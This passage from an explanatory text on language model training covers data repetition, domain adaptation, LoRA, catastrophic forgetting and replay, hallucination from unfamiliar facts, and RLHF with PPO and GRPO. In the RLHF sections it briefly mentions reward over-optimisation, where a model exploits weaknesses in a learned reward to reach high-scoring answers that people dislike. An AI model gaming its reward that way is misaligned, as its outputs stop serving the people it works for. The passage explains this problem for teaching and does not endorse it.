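Prabhudesai and colleagues believe that diffusion models make better use of repeated text because they learn to predict words in many different orders. When they trained next-word models on text with its tokens rearranged into 16 different orders, the loss came close to that of diffusion models. Hiding some of the input from ordinary next-word models didn't help.

Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* They trained models with 600 million parameters on 3 billion tokens for 120 epochs. One was a next-word model that still predicted every token from left to right, but with random tokens missing from its input, which they call token dropout. Other models used stronger versions of two older methods against overfitting (regularisation). Weight decay, which AdamW already includes, gradually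 shrinks all weights. Ordinary dropout randomly sets some of the numbers inside a layer to zero during training.

| Training method | Average score on six tests |
|---|---|
| Next-word, standard settings | 46.8 |
| Next-word with token dropout | 48.0 |
| Masked diffusion | 48.1 |
| Next-word with strong weight decay | 50.0 |
| Next-word with dropout in the feed-forward layers | 51.3 |

With token dropout, the next-word model scored almost the same as the diffusion model, so the missing input seems to matter more than the order of prediction. Two older methods, weight decay and dropout, did even better, which fits the idea that repetition does harm through memorisation. Weight decay gradually erases changes that only a few passages support, and dropout makes recall of a passage less reliable when it depends on a few particular key-value pairs.

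The two teams' results on masking may differ because of their training times. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained their masked next-word models for 50 epochs and compared them with a diffusion model trained for 500. In Gao and colleagues' runs, heavy token dropout raised the loss at first and helped only later.

Gao and colleagues didn't test whether diffusion models would also benefit from stronger regularisation. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, did this with weight decay, using models with 257 million parameters and 100 million unique tokens. The losses on new text were:

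| | Usual weight decay (0.1) | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Masked diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

The diffusion model is clearly better than the next-word model at the usual weight decay, as in the earlier studies. Under strong weight decay, the two are about equal, given that the diffusion loss is only an upper bound. The diffusion model might improve further with its own tuning, because Xu and colleagues tuned the weight decay only for next-word models. Still, most of the large advantage that Prabhudesai and colleagues reported seems to come from comparing diffusion models with poorly regularised next-word models. Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay or dropout, so well-regularised models can probably benefit from more epochs than the pair's formulas suggest.

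Masking still improves a well-regularised next-word model. Xu and colleagues trained such models on each text twice per step, once complete and once with random tokens masked, and added the two losses. This lowered the loss on new text at every model size, from 3.347 to 3.317 for the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters. They estimate that the gain is roughly equivalent to having 1.3 times as much unique text, but the method requires a second pass through the network for every batch.

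## What does further training on one domain change?

A hospital or law firm that wants a language model for its own documents rarely trains one from scratch. It usually takes an existing model and trains it further. Continued pretraining keeps the original objective, masked-word or next-word, and changes only the text, for example to medical papers or court rulings. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses examples of the task itself, such as sentences with labels or questions with answers. For a question x and an example answer y, the SFT loss of a next-word model is

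L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The sum covers only the answer, so the coefficient c in the general update formula is 1 for the answer's tokens and 0 for the question's tokens. An encoder normally gets a small new output layer that predicts the labels, and the errors pass back from that layer through the rest of the network.

Continued pretraining uses far more text than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining Meta's Llama-2-7B, a next-word model, on 20 billion tokens of Python code, and separately used SFT to train it on 73 million tokens of programming questions with answers. After continued pretraining, the model solved at most 26.3 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. After SFT, it solved 49.7 per cent, because the SFT examples looked much more like the test. SFT also did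 more damage to the model's other abilities.

### Continued pretraining

Developers had already adapted encoders to single fields. In *Don't Stop Pretraining* (2020), Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues compared four fields and named the method domain-adaptive pretraining. They continued RoBERTa's masked-word training for one pass over 2 to 8 billion tokens from each field, then fine-tuned the resulting models on eight classification tasks. As a control, they also fine-tuned models adapted to an unrelated field.

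| Field | Masked-word loss before and after | Task | RoBERTa | Right field | Unrelated field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 1.32 → 0.99 | Relations between chemicals and proteins | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 |
| Computer science | 1.63 → 1.34 | Purpose of a citation | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 |
| News | 1.08 → 1.16 | Topic of an article | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| Reviews | 2.10 → 1.93 | Opinion in a film review | 95.0 | 95.4 | 94.1 |

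The gains were largest in biomedicine and computer science, whose vocabulary differed most from that of RoBERTa's original training text. Further training on news, which was already part of that text, helped little. Training on an unrelated field usually made results worse, so more training alone doesn't explain the gains. The 12-point gain on citations was measured on only 139 test examples, so its size is uncertain.

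Gururangan and colleagues also continued pretraining on the task's own training texts, without the labels. Because these sets were small, the model made 100 passes over them, with new masks each time. This raised the score for judging whether customers would find a review helpful from 65.1 to 68.5, compared with 66.5 for training on text from the whole field, and it took much less computation. Next-word models can also benefit from repeated domain text. Wang and colleagues (see the discussion of repeated passes) kept the total at 5 billion tokens and varied how many times the same 100 million tokens of mathematics appeared among general text. Thirty repetitions gave clearly better results in mathematics than one.

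### A detour through next-word training

An encoder can switch to a different objective for part of its domain training. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, adapted ModernBERT, a recent English encoder, and its French counterpart ModernCamemBERT to biomedical text. In the first phase, they blocked attention to later words and trained the models on next-word prediction. In the second, they restored attention in both directions and returned to masked-word training at 15 per cent masking, using a tenth as many tokens as in the first. The comparison models were trained on the same text in the same two phases, but with masked-word training in both, at 30 per cent masking and then 15 per cent.

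| Model | Tokens in first phase | Masked-word only | With detour | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, 150M parameters | 10 billion | 58.9 | 61.6 | 2.8 |
| French, 350M | 25 billion | 63.0 | 64.2 | 1.2 |
| English, 150M | 10 billion | 77.3 | 77.8 | 0.5 |
| English, 150M | 50 billion | 77.7 | 78.0 | 0.3 |
| English, 350M | 50 billion | 77.9 | 78.7 | 0.8 |

The scores are averages over 8 French and 11 English biomedical tasks, and the gains were calculated before rounding. The smaller French model improved on all eight tasks, mostly on classifying long clinical documents and hardly at all on finding medical terms. Touchent and de la Clergerie think the English gains are smaller because ModernBERT had probably already trained on biomedical papers, while ModernCamemBERT had trained on general web text. This explanation agrees with Gururangan and colleagues' results, although the French and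 English experiments also used different tasks and training texts.

To find out which layers mattered, the researchers first compared the models' internal vectors layer by layer. Their baseline was the difference between two masked-word models trained identically except for the random seed. In layers 0 to 7 of 22, the difference between the detour model and a masked-word model was 5 to 44 times the baseline. In the middle and upper layers, it was about equal to the baseline.

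They then repeated the detour on the smaller French model with some layers frozen, meaning that the program set those layers' gradients to zero.

| Training of the French 150M model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Masked-word only | 58.9 |
| Detour, nothing frozen | 61.6 |
| Detour, layers 0–7 frozen in the next-word phase | 59.3 |
| Detour, layers 8–14 frozen in the next-word phase | 61.2 |
| Detour, layers 0–7 frozen during the return to masking | 61.2 |

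Freezing the low layers during the next-word phase gave results statistically indistinguishable from masked-word training alone. Freezing the middle layers reduced performance only slightly. The extra benefit of the next-word phase therefore depends on changes to the low layers. In the next-word model that Geva and colleagues examined, these layers mostly respond to wording, so it makes sense that they would have to change for a field with its own vocabulary.

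ModernCamemBERT scored 56.7 before any biomedical training, and the model with frozen low layers still gained 2.6 points, so the results don't show that the low layers hold all the new domain knowledge. The low layers could also change when that model returned to masking, and nobody froze layers 15 to 21.

Copying layers between finished models gave a different result. On one diagnosis task, the detour model scored 7.1 points higher than the masked-word model. Copying the detour model's low layers into the masked-word model lowered the score by 0.9 points, while copying the detour model's middle layers closed 35 per cent of the gap. The higher layers seem to adapt to the changed low layers during training, so neither set works well without the other.

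The change also survives the return to masked-word training, even when that phase is as long as the detour. Touchent and de la Clergerie argue that masking 15 per cent of words gives a loss at only 15 per cent of positions, which is too weak a signal to undo the effect of next-word training, which gives a loss at every position. In a reverse test, they gave Gemma 3, a small next-word model, a masked-word detour. Much less of the change remained after it returned to next-word training, as expected from their explanation, but the two models also differ in family and language.

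A sparse signal may not fully explain why the features last. Errors from hidden words also reach the low layers at visible words, and billions of tokens should be enough to remove features that hurt masked-word prediction. The features may last because they help with both objectives, in which case the gradient would not remove them.

The number of predictions may also explain much of the gain. The English model trained on 50 billion tokens with 30 per cent masking made 15 billion predictions and scored 77.7. The detour model with 10 billion next-word predictions scored 77.8. The two runs used somewhat different text, but the comparison suggests that the detour is mainly a faster way to train.

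### LoRA

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, which takes a lot of memory and produces a complete new copy of the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original matrix W and learns a small addition to it:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has m rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The rank r is small, often between 8 and 64, and α is a fixed scaling factor. Training adjusts r(m + n) numbers instead of mn. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, that is 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.8 per cent of the 16,777,216 in the full matrix.

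Training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so that BA is zero and the model behaves exactly as before. Leaving out the factor α/r, the outer-product rule gives the updates

ΔB = −η xᵀ(δAᵀ)

ΔA = −η (xB)ᵀδ

In the first step only B changes, because xB is still zero. The product BA can have at most r independent directions, however long training lasts. Biderman and colleagues found that full fine-tuning changes the matrices in 10 to 100 times as many directions as typical LoRA settings allow.

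The small matrices, together called an adapter, can be stored and shared without the model. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* measured the capacity of adapters by training them on random strings, as Morris and colleagues had done with whole models. The frozen model had 2.2 million parameters.

| What training could change | Trainable numbers | Bits stored per number |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
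| LoRA on all layers, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on feed-forward layers, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on attention layers, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |

An adapter on the feed-forward layers stored about 50 per cent more than an adapter of nearly the same size on the attention layers. This is probably because a feed-forward adapter directly changes the vector at the position where the model makes its prediction, while an attention adapter works through averages over earlier positions.

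*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* estimates that a rank-16 adapter for a model with 7 billion parameters could hold about 10 megabytes, assuming 2 bits per adapter parameter. This is enough to matter for privacy. When the researchers planted random eight-digit codes in SFT data and made three passes over it, the adapter stored 4.5 of a code's 26.4 bits if the code appeared once in the data, and 23.8 bits if it appeared 16 times.

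### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

Ten megabytes is about one bit for each of the 73 million tokens in Biderman and colleagues' programming examples, but only 0.004 bits for each of the 20 billion tokens in their Python corpus. This may be one reason why LoRA kept up with full fine-tuning in SFT but not in continued pretraining. In SFT on code, LoRA at rank 256 solved 49.8 per cent of HumanEval, the same as full fine-tuning, while rank 16 reached only 35.8 per cent after four epochs. In continued pretraining, even rank 256 fell short:

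| Continued pretraining on | Method | New field | Earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | Full fine-tuning | 26.3 | 54.5 |
| Python code | LoRA, rank 256 | 22.4 | 61.7 |
| Mathematics | Full fine-tuning | 29.3 | 61.3 |
| Mathematics | LoRA, rank 256 | 20.3 | 61.6 |

The third column gives each method's best score on HumanEval or GSM8K. The last column gives its average score on three tests of common sense and school science after 16 to 20 billion tokens. LoRA learned less in both code and mathematics. It forgot much less when trained on code, but not noticeably less when trained on mathematics, perhaps because the mathematical web pages contained a lot of ordinary English and so caused little forgetting with either method.

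A model tends to forget less when training changes it less, so a fair test must compare forgetting at the same level of new learning. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) made this comparison and found that LoRA usually still caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning, though some choices of α and learning rate made it cause more. It also found that LoRA adds strong new directions to the weight matrices, which it calls intruder dimensions, while full fine-tuning keeps most of the original structure.

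Biderman and colleagues picked the learning rate that gave each method the best results on the new task. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, compared the methods over a range of learning rates. In their tests on GPT-2, every LoRA model had a fully fine-tuned counterpart that learned at least as much and forgot less. Results for Llama-2-7B on mathematics were similar. When Liu and colleagues looked only at the best learning rate for the new task, they reproduced the earlier result, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

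Their result depends on using the same optimiser as in pretraining. A GPT-2 model pretrained with AdamW forgot less when they also fine-tuned it with AdamW, and one pretrained with Muon did better with Muon. They argue that each optimiser leaves a typical pattern in a model's internal vectors, and that updates from the same optimiser fit this pattern and disturb it less.

Two other papers suggest that LoRA's results depend on when and how it is applied. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) analysed a simplified network that learns one task and then another. LoRA protected the first task only if the network's units had not yet specialised in it. Once they had, LoRA reused those units, and the network forgot as much as it did with full fine-tuning. Sawada and Goyal (2026) found in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*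 that LoRA updates spread over far fewer directions than their rank allows. Adding a penalty that encourages a wider spread improved the models' predictions of Wikipedia text at every rank from 16 upwards.

LoRA's clearest advantage is therefore that it saves memory and storage. It can also limit forgetting, but a developer who can run full fine-tuning may get the same protection from a lower learning rate.

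### Why new training damages old abilities

Catastrophic forgetting is a severe loss of earlier abilities during training on something new. It happens because the model uses the same weights for many purposes. A training step on one text also changes the outputs for other texts with overlapping vectors, and the loss for the new text does not measure the damage.

The simplest case has one output and two weights. The old input (1, 0) should give 1, and the new input (0.8, 0.6) should give 0.

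| | Weights | Output for old input | Output for new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before new training | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.8 |
| After training on the new input only | (0.36, −0.48) | 0.36 | 0 |
| After training on both inputs | (1, −1.33) | 1 | 0 |

Gradient descent on the new input alone can only add multiples of (0.8, 0.6) to the weights. It stops at the first point where the new output is correct, and by then the old output has fallen to 0.36. Some weights give both correct outputs, but training reaches them only if the old input is still in the training data. If a third input also had a required output, two weights usually could not produce all three correct outputs.

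Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, observed this kind of overwriting in a next-word model with 44 million parameters. They trained it on biographies of invented people and then fine-tuned it on biographies of new ones. Within a few hundred steps, the model lost much of what it had learned about the first group while learning almost nothing about the new people. It began to learn about them only after much longer training.

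Before fine-tuning, the model already made confident but wrong predictions about people it had never seen. Confident mistakes produce errors close to 1, which may be why the first steps did so much damage. The attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning, and a small network without attention layers showed the same kind of forgetting. Zucchet and colleagues therefore conclude that new key-value pairs in the feed-forward layers corrupt the old ones.

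In a larger model, the amount of forgetting can depend heavily on the training settings. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned the next-word model Qwen2.5-7B on examples of using software tools and compared two settings. The model trained with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 percentage points lower on tool use, equivalent to one correct answer on the 97-question test. It scored 9.27 points higher on a set of earlier abilities that included coding, mathematics and general knowledge.

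A developer who looked only at results on the new task would have chosen the more damaging setting. Joshi and colleagues therefore recommend choosing settings by the sum of the gain on the new task and the change in earlier abilities. Their result also weakens the claim, drawn from comparisons with reinforcement learning, that SFT causes forgetting because it trains the model on answers it didn't generate.

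### Lower learning rates and replay

Lowering the learning rate in a deep network changes the final weights, whereas in the two-weight example it would only slow training down. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four next-word models with a billion parameters each at several learning rates and compared them at the same training loss. The models trained at higher rates did worse on six tests of general ability, and their internal vectors had rotated further from those of the base model.

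The researchers looked at single steps to see why. Going halfway along a step gives more than half of the reduction in loss, because the loss falls more slowly later in the step, but only about half of the rotation. Many small steps therefore reach the same loss with less disturbance than a few large ones.

Reducing forgetting by lowering the learning rate requires more computation. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found that at low learning rates, halving the rate roughly doubles the number of steps needed, and that the benefit eventually levels off. If the number of steps is fixed, the model performs worse on the new task. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that a small fixed rate severely reduced performance on the new task, and proposes lowering the rate only for batches with a high risk of forgetting.

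The other main remedy is replay, which mixes old text into the new training data. Marek and colleagues add a second loss for the old text:

L = L_new + λ L_replay

They get the best results when L_replay is the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the current ones. The error at each token's logit is then the token's current probability minus its original probability, which is zero at the start and grows only if the predictions change. In contrast, an ordinary next-word loss on old text would also push the model to keep learning that text.

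Developers often don't have the original training data, but a next-word model can generate a substitute. Given only the marker for the start of a text, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct produced passages that resembled its pretraining data, such as the opening of a medical paper or a piece of code. Marek and colleagues used such passages while fine-tuning the model to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. With the KL loss, the model kept nearly all of its accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. Replaying another model's pretraining data with an ordinary next-word loss made it forget more than using no replay, probably because that text was new to the model.

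Replay also allows higher learning rates, which saves time. In the same team's test on mathematical text, replay clearly beat LoRA, which learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning. However, all methods used the same very low learning rate, which may have been too low for LoRA.

Replay can't help if the model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues pretrained a tiny model with 6 million parameters and then trained it on Spanish. After pretraining on 20 tokens per parameter, it could improve its Spanish without getting worse at English. After 17,000 tokens per parameter, any improvement in Spanish made its English worse. Rofin and colleagues offer another reason why long pretraining makes models more fragile. They believe that lowering the learning rate towards the end of pretraining leaves the model more sensitive to small changes in its weights. The two explanations are compatible,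 and the second may matter more for large models, which are further from their capacity limit.

Replay was less effective in Zucchet and colleagues' experiment, where it reduced the final loss of old facts but didn't prevent the initial collapse. The results may differ because the two teams measured different things. A sample of old text can protect general abilities that many passages draw on, but to retain a fact about one person, the model may need to see that person's biography again. Marek and colleagues' results therefore don't guarantee that rare facts survive.

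### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know makes it hallucinate, meaning that it gives false answers as if they were true (*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, 2024). They used Google's PaLM 2-S, a next-word model, and short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?"

They first asked the base model every question many times, with ten different prompts. If it never gave the right answer, they classed the fact as unknown, which applied to 36 per cent of the facts. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

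The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on the test questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference. With further training, the model learned them too, and its accuracy on other questions fell. The relation was close to linear:

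accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned, as fractions of all examples. A model that has learned a set of only known facts should therefore score about 44 per cent, and one that has learned a set of only unknown facts about 29 per cent.

Gekhman and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned model on questions that the base model had answered reliably. After 50 epochs of training on unknown facts alone, the model got 55.8 per cent of these questions right, compared with 95.6 per cent when training stopped early. The best training set consisted of facts that the base model got right only some of the time, rather than unknown facts or the most familiar ones.

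A developer can avoid most of the damage by stopping training early or removing the unknown examples. The study counted wrong answers as hallucinations, and its examples always gave an answer. A model that also learns to say "I don't know" might behave differently.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, repeated the test with invented people, which let them control exactly what the model had learned. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on each person's years of birth and death, subject of study and university. They then fine-tuned it on questions about these facts, but for one kind, such as subject of study, they used only people who were not in the earlier training. Its accuracy on that kind of question fell by more than half, even for people it had already learned about. Accuracy on other kinds of questions and on real-world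 facts also fell, but by less.

The total share of unknown facts mattered less than whether all the facts of one kind were unfamiliar. The harm was small when only a few of the questions about subjects of study concerned unknown people and the rest concerned familiar ones. It became severe when the researchers removed the rest.

The fine-tuned models also attended less to the person's name when answering. The update rule for attention would produce this if an unknown person's name doesn't help to predict the answer, because training lowers the scores of unhelpful words. Zucchet and colleagues, by contrast, found stable attention patterns and identified overwritten feed-forward memories as the cause.

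Both mechanisms may be real, and one of Dang and colleagues' experiments helps separate them. They added a small number of known facts near the end of fine-tuning, and both the attention to names and the accuracy largely recovered. The test questions were about people who didn't appear in the added examples, so the model couldn't have relearned their details there. Most of the facts must still have been in the weights, and fine-tuning had mainly disrupted the model's ability to retrieve them.

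## How do human preferences become changes to the weights?

Supervised fine-tuning needs an example answer for every question. But a request such as "Write a friendly reminder about an unpaid invoice" has thousands of acceptable answers, and most people find it easier to choose the better of two drafts than to write an ideal one. Feedback training turns these choices into weight updates. Nearly all work on feedback training uses next-word models.

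In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed the approach on simulated robots and Atari games. In reinforcement learning, a program tries things out, and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. This can take hundreds or thousands of hours of trials, far too many for people to judge. Contractors therefore compared only some pairs of clips of the program's behaviour, each clip one or two seconds long. A second network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. People judged less than 1 per cent of what the program did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

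Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3 at OpenAI. They called the result InstructGPT, and its three steps became the standard recipe for RLHF:

1. People write example answers, and SFT trains the model to reproduce them.
2. People rank answers that the model has written, and a reward model learns to predict the rankings.
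3. Reinforcement learning changes the model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

### Demonstrations and rankings

About 40 contractors produced the human data. The first step trained GPT-3 for 16 passes over roughly 13,000 prompts with example answers, using the ordinary next-word loss. The loss on new examples began to rise after the first pass, but raters judged that further passes still improved the answers. The loss measures how well the model predicts one particular wording, so it can be high even when the model gives a good answer in other words.

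For the second step, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers gives 6 pairs to compare, and a ranking of nine gives 36. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, because each answer appeared in as many as eight pairs. They fixed this by putting all the pairs for one prompt into the same training step.

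The reward model was a copy of the SFT model with 6 billion parameters. In place of the output matrix, it had a layer that gives one number, the score r, for a whole answer. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns two scores into a probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

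The formula is a softmax over two candidates, and the loss is again cross-entropy, with the rater's choice as the right answer. Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer a score of 0 and the other a score of 1. The softmax gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.27. The errors are −0.73 for the chosen answer's score and 0.73 for the other's, and backpropagation carries them into the reward model's weights as usual.

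The rater's choice only determines which of the two scores gets the negative error. It doesn't show whether the rater cared about accuracy, politeness or length, so the reward model has to learn this from many comparisons. Even if the contractors had ranked nine answers every time, the 33,000 rankings would contain less than 100 kilobytes of information. Most of the reward model's ability to identify good answers must therefore come from its earlier training.

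Disagreement between raters limits how far apart the scores move. If 73 per cent of raters prefer A to B, the loss is lowest when A's score is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1 point, above B's. If they split evenly, the loss is lowest when the scores are equal. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. Reward models each trained on the rankings of four fifths of the contractors predicted those contractors' choices 72.4 per cent of the time and the others' choices 69.6 per cent of the time. The score therefore reflects the average taste of a small group, and Ouyang and colleagues say that the method aligns the model with these people's preferences and not with human values in general.

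### Reward minus a penalty

The third step used about 31,000 further prompts, for which nobody wrote or ranked anything. The model writes an answer y to a prompt x, and the reward model scores it. Training then tries to raise the average of

R = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the current model writes this answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model. If the current model is ten times as likely to write the answer as the reference model, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β = 0.1 the answer loses 0.23 points. Averaged over the model's own answers, this logarithm is the KL divergence between the two models, so the second term is called the KL penalty.

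The penalty is there because a reward model is accurate only for text similar to the answers it was trained on. Without the penalty, the model can drift towards strange answers that score highly but that people would dislike, a problem known as over-optimisation. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adds that the penalty keeps the answers varied, because otherwise the model could always give the highest-scoring answer.

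New rankings also help keep the reward model accurate. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training stopped the program from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Ouyang and colleagues could repeat the second and third steps with answers from the improved model, although most of their comparisons came from SFT models. Their final version also mixed in next-word training on pretraining text, a form of replay that reduced the loss of earlier abilities.

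Human judgements change the chat model's weights only through losses. The demonstrations are used in the SFT loss, which updates the chat model directly. The rankings are used in a separate loss to train the reward model, whose scores then scale the chat model's updates. If those scores don't match what people prefer, the chat model learns the reward model's errors.

### The policy gradient

The score depends on a finished text, and the model produces that text by picking tokens at random. No gradient can pass through a random pick, which is the same obstacle that kept the discriminator's error from reaching the generator in ELECTRA. Reinforcement learning gets around it with a short calculation. The average reward for a prompt is

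J = Σ_y π(y|x) R(y), summed over all possible answers

The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

∇J = Σ_y π(y|x) R(y) ∇log π(y|x)

(The penalty inside R also depends on the weights, but the extra term this produces averages to zero.) The sum weights each answer by the probability that the model writes it, so a program can estimate the sum by having the model write some answers and averaging R(y) ∇log π(y|x) over them. Reinforcement learning researchers call the model a policy, so they call this estimate the policy gradient.

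The logarithm of an answer's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens:

log π(y|x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Each term is minus the loss from ordinary word prediction. The policy gradient for an answer is therefore the gradient that SFT would use if the answer were a training example, multiplied by the reward.

Using the reward itself as the multiplier would be inefficient. If all scores are positive, every answer the model writes becomes more likely at that step, including the bad ones, and the good answers win only because they get larger pushes. Developers therefore subtract the reward they expected for the prompt, b, and use the difference A = R − b, called the advantage. This doesn't change the gradient on average, because the probabilities of all answers always add up to one:

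Σ_y π(y|x) b ∇log π(y|x) = b ∇ Σ_y π(y|x) = b ∇1 = 0

The weight update for one answer becomes

ΔW = −η Σₜ A xₜᵀδₜ

which is the general update formula with the coefficient c equal to A. Answers that turn out better than expected become more likely, and answers that turn out worse become less likely.

In the small vocabulary from earlier, the model gives "Paris", "Lyon" and "Rome" probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose it produces "Lyon" and the advantage is −0.5. If "Lyon" were the right word, the errors would be 0.67, −0.76 and 0.09. Multiplied by −0.5, they become −0.33, 0.38 and −0.05. A step in the opposite direction lowers the logit of "Lyon" and raises the other two, "Paris" far more than "Rome". A negative advantage doesn't indicate which word is right, so the update raises the other logits in proportion to the probabilities the model already gave those words.

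In this simple form, every token in an answer has the same coefficient. If a good answer contains a wrong sentence, the step makes that sentence more likely too. Training separates the wrong sentence from the good parts of the answer only over many answers, some with the sentence and some without it.

### Clipping in PPO

Writing answers takes a lot of computation, so developers would like to make several updates with each batch of answers. But after the first update, the model is no longer the one that wrote them. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which InstructGPT used, deals with this problem. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, track how much the probability of each token has changed since the model wrote it:

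ρₜ = π(yₜ) / π_old(yₜ)

Both probabilities take the prompt and the earlier tokens into account, and π_old is the model that wrote the answer. For each token, PPO tries to raise

min( ρₜA, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

The clip function replaces any value outside the range with the nearest end of the range. With the common setting ε = 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when the model wrote it. Its gradient pushes the probability up to a limit of 0.12 if its advantage is positive, or down to a limit of 0.08 if its advantage is negative, and is zero past that limit. If updates for other tokens have moved the probability the wrong way, the minimum in the formula keeps the gradient active so that training can correct it. In the general update formula, the coefficient is ρₜA until the probability reaches its limit, and then 0.

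Clipping doesn't strictly limit the change, because updates for other tokens can still push a probability above 0.12. But it makes repeated updates much safer. On seven simulated robot tasks, where 0 was the score of a random policy and 1 the best result, Schulman and colleagues got an average of 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty. With a KL penalty instead of clipping, the average was between 0.62 and 0.74. These experiments used tiny networks and didn't involve language, so the exact numbers mean little for chat models.

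PPO also needs an estimate of the expected reward. A value model, another network, normally provides this by predicting the final reward from the text written so far. Each token can then have a different advantage, because the prediction can rise after a good sentence and fall after a bad one. This prediction is difficult for language model answers, though, because the reward model usually scores only the complete answer.

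### GRPO and the group average

The value model is often as large as the chat model, and developers also have to train it. *DeepSeekMath*'s main contribution to feedback training was a way to do without it, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage comes from comparing its reward with those of the others:

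Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

In a simple example, a correct answer to a mathematics question receives a reward of 1 and a wrong answer receives 0. If the model writes four answers and only one is correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

| Correct answers out of four | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
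| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

Rare successes and rare failures each have a large effect on the weights. Questions that the model always or never solves produce no update, so developers need questions that it solves only some of the time. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to each question, which makes at least one success on a hard question more likely. It also tried scoring each step of a solution separately, so that a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps.

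GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, but the clipping had no effect in the *DeepSeekMath* run. The developers made only one update for each batch of answers, so ρₜ was always exactly 1.

The KL penalty moves from the reward into the loss. For each token, GRPO adds β(k − log k − 1), where k is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its current probability. Working out the gradient gives a total coefficient of

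c = A + β(k − 1)

when ρₜ is 1. With *DeepSeekMath*'s β of 0.04, a token whose probability has doubled since the start has k = 0.5, and the penalty subtracts 0.02 from its coefficient. If the probability has halved, k is 2 and the penalty adds 0.04. The penalty thus pulls each token back towards its old probability, but the pull is weak compared with typical advantages of around 1. GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by its length, so a token in a long answer gets a smaller push than one in a short answer with the same advantage.

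Some later methods drop the KL penalty. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats PPO, GRPO and a variant called DAPO as versions of one objective, with β set to zero in DAPO. *AgentMath* (2025) follows DAPO and leaves out the penalty so that the model explores more. It also raises the upper clipping limit, which lets the probabilities of unlikely tokens increase more. Dropping the penalty is easier to justify when a program checks the answers, because the program can still tell whether a sum is correct after the chat model has moved far enough from the reference model to make a reward model unreliable.

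### The best possible model

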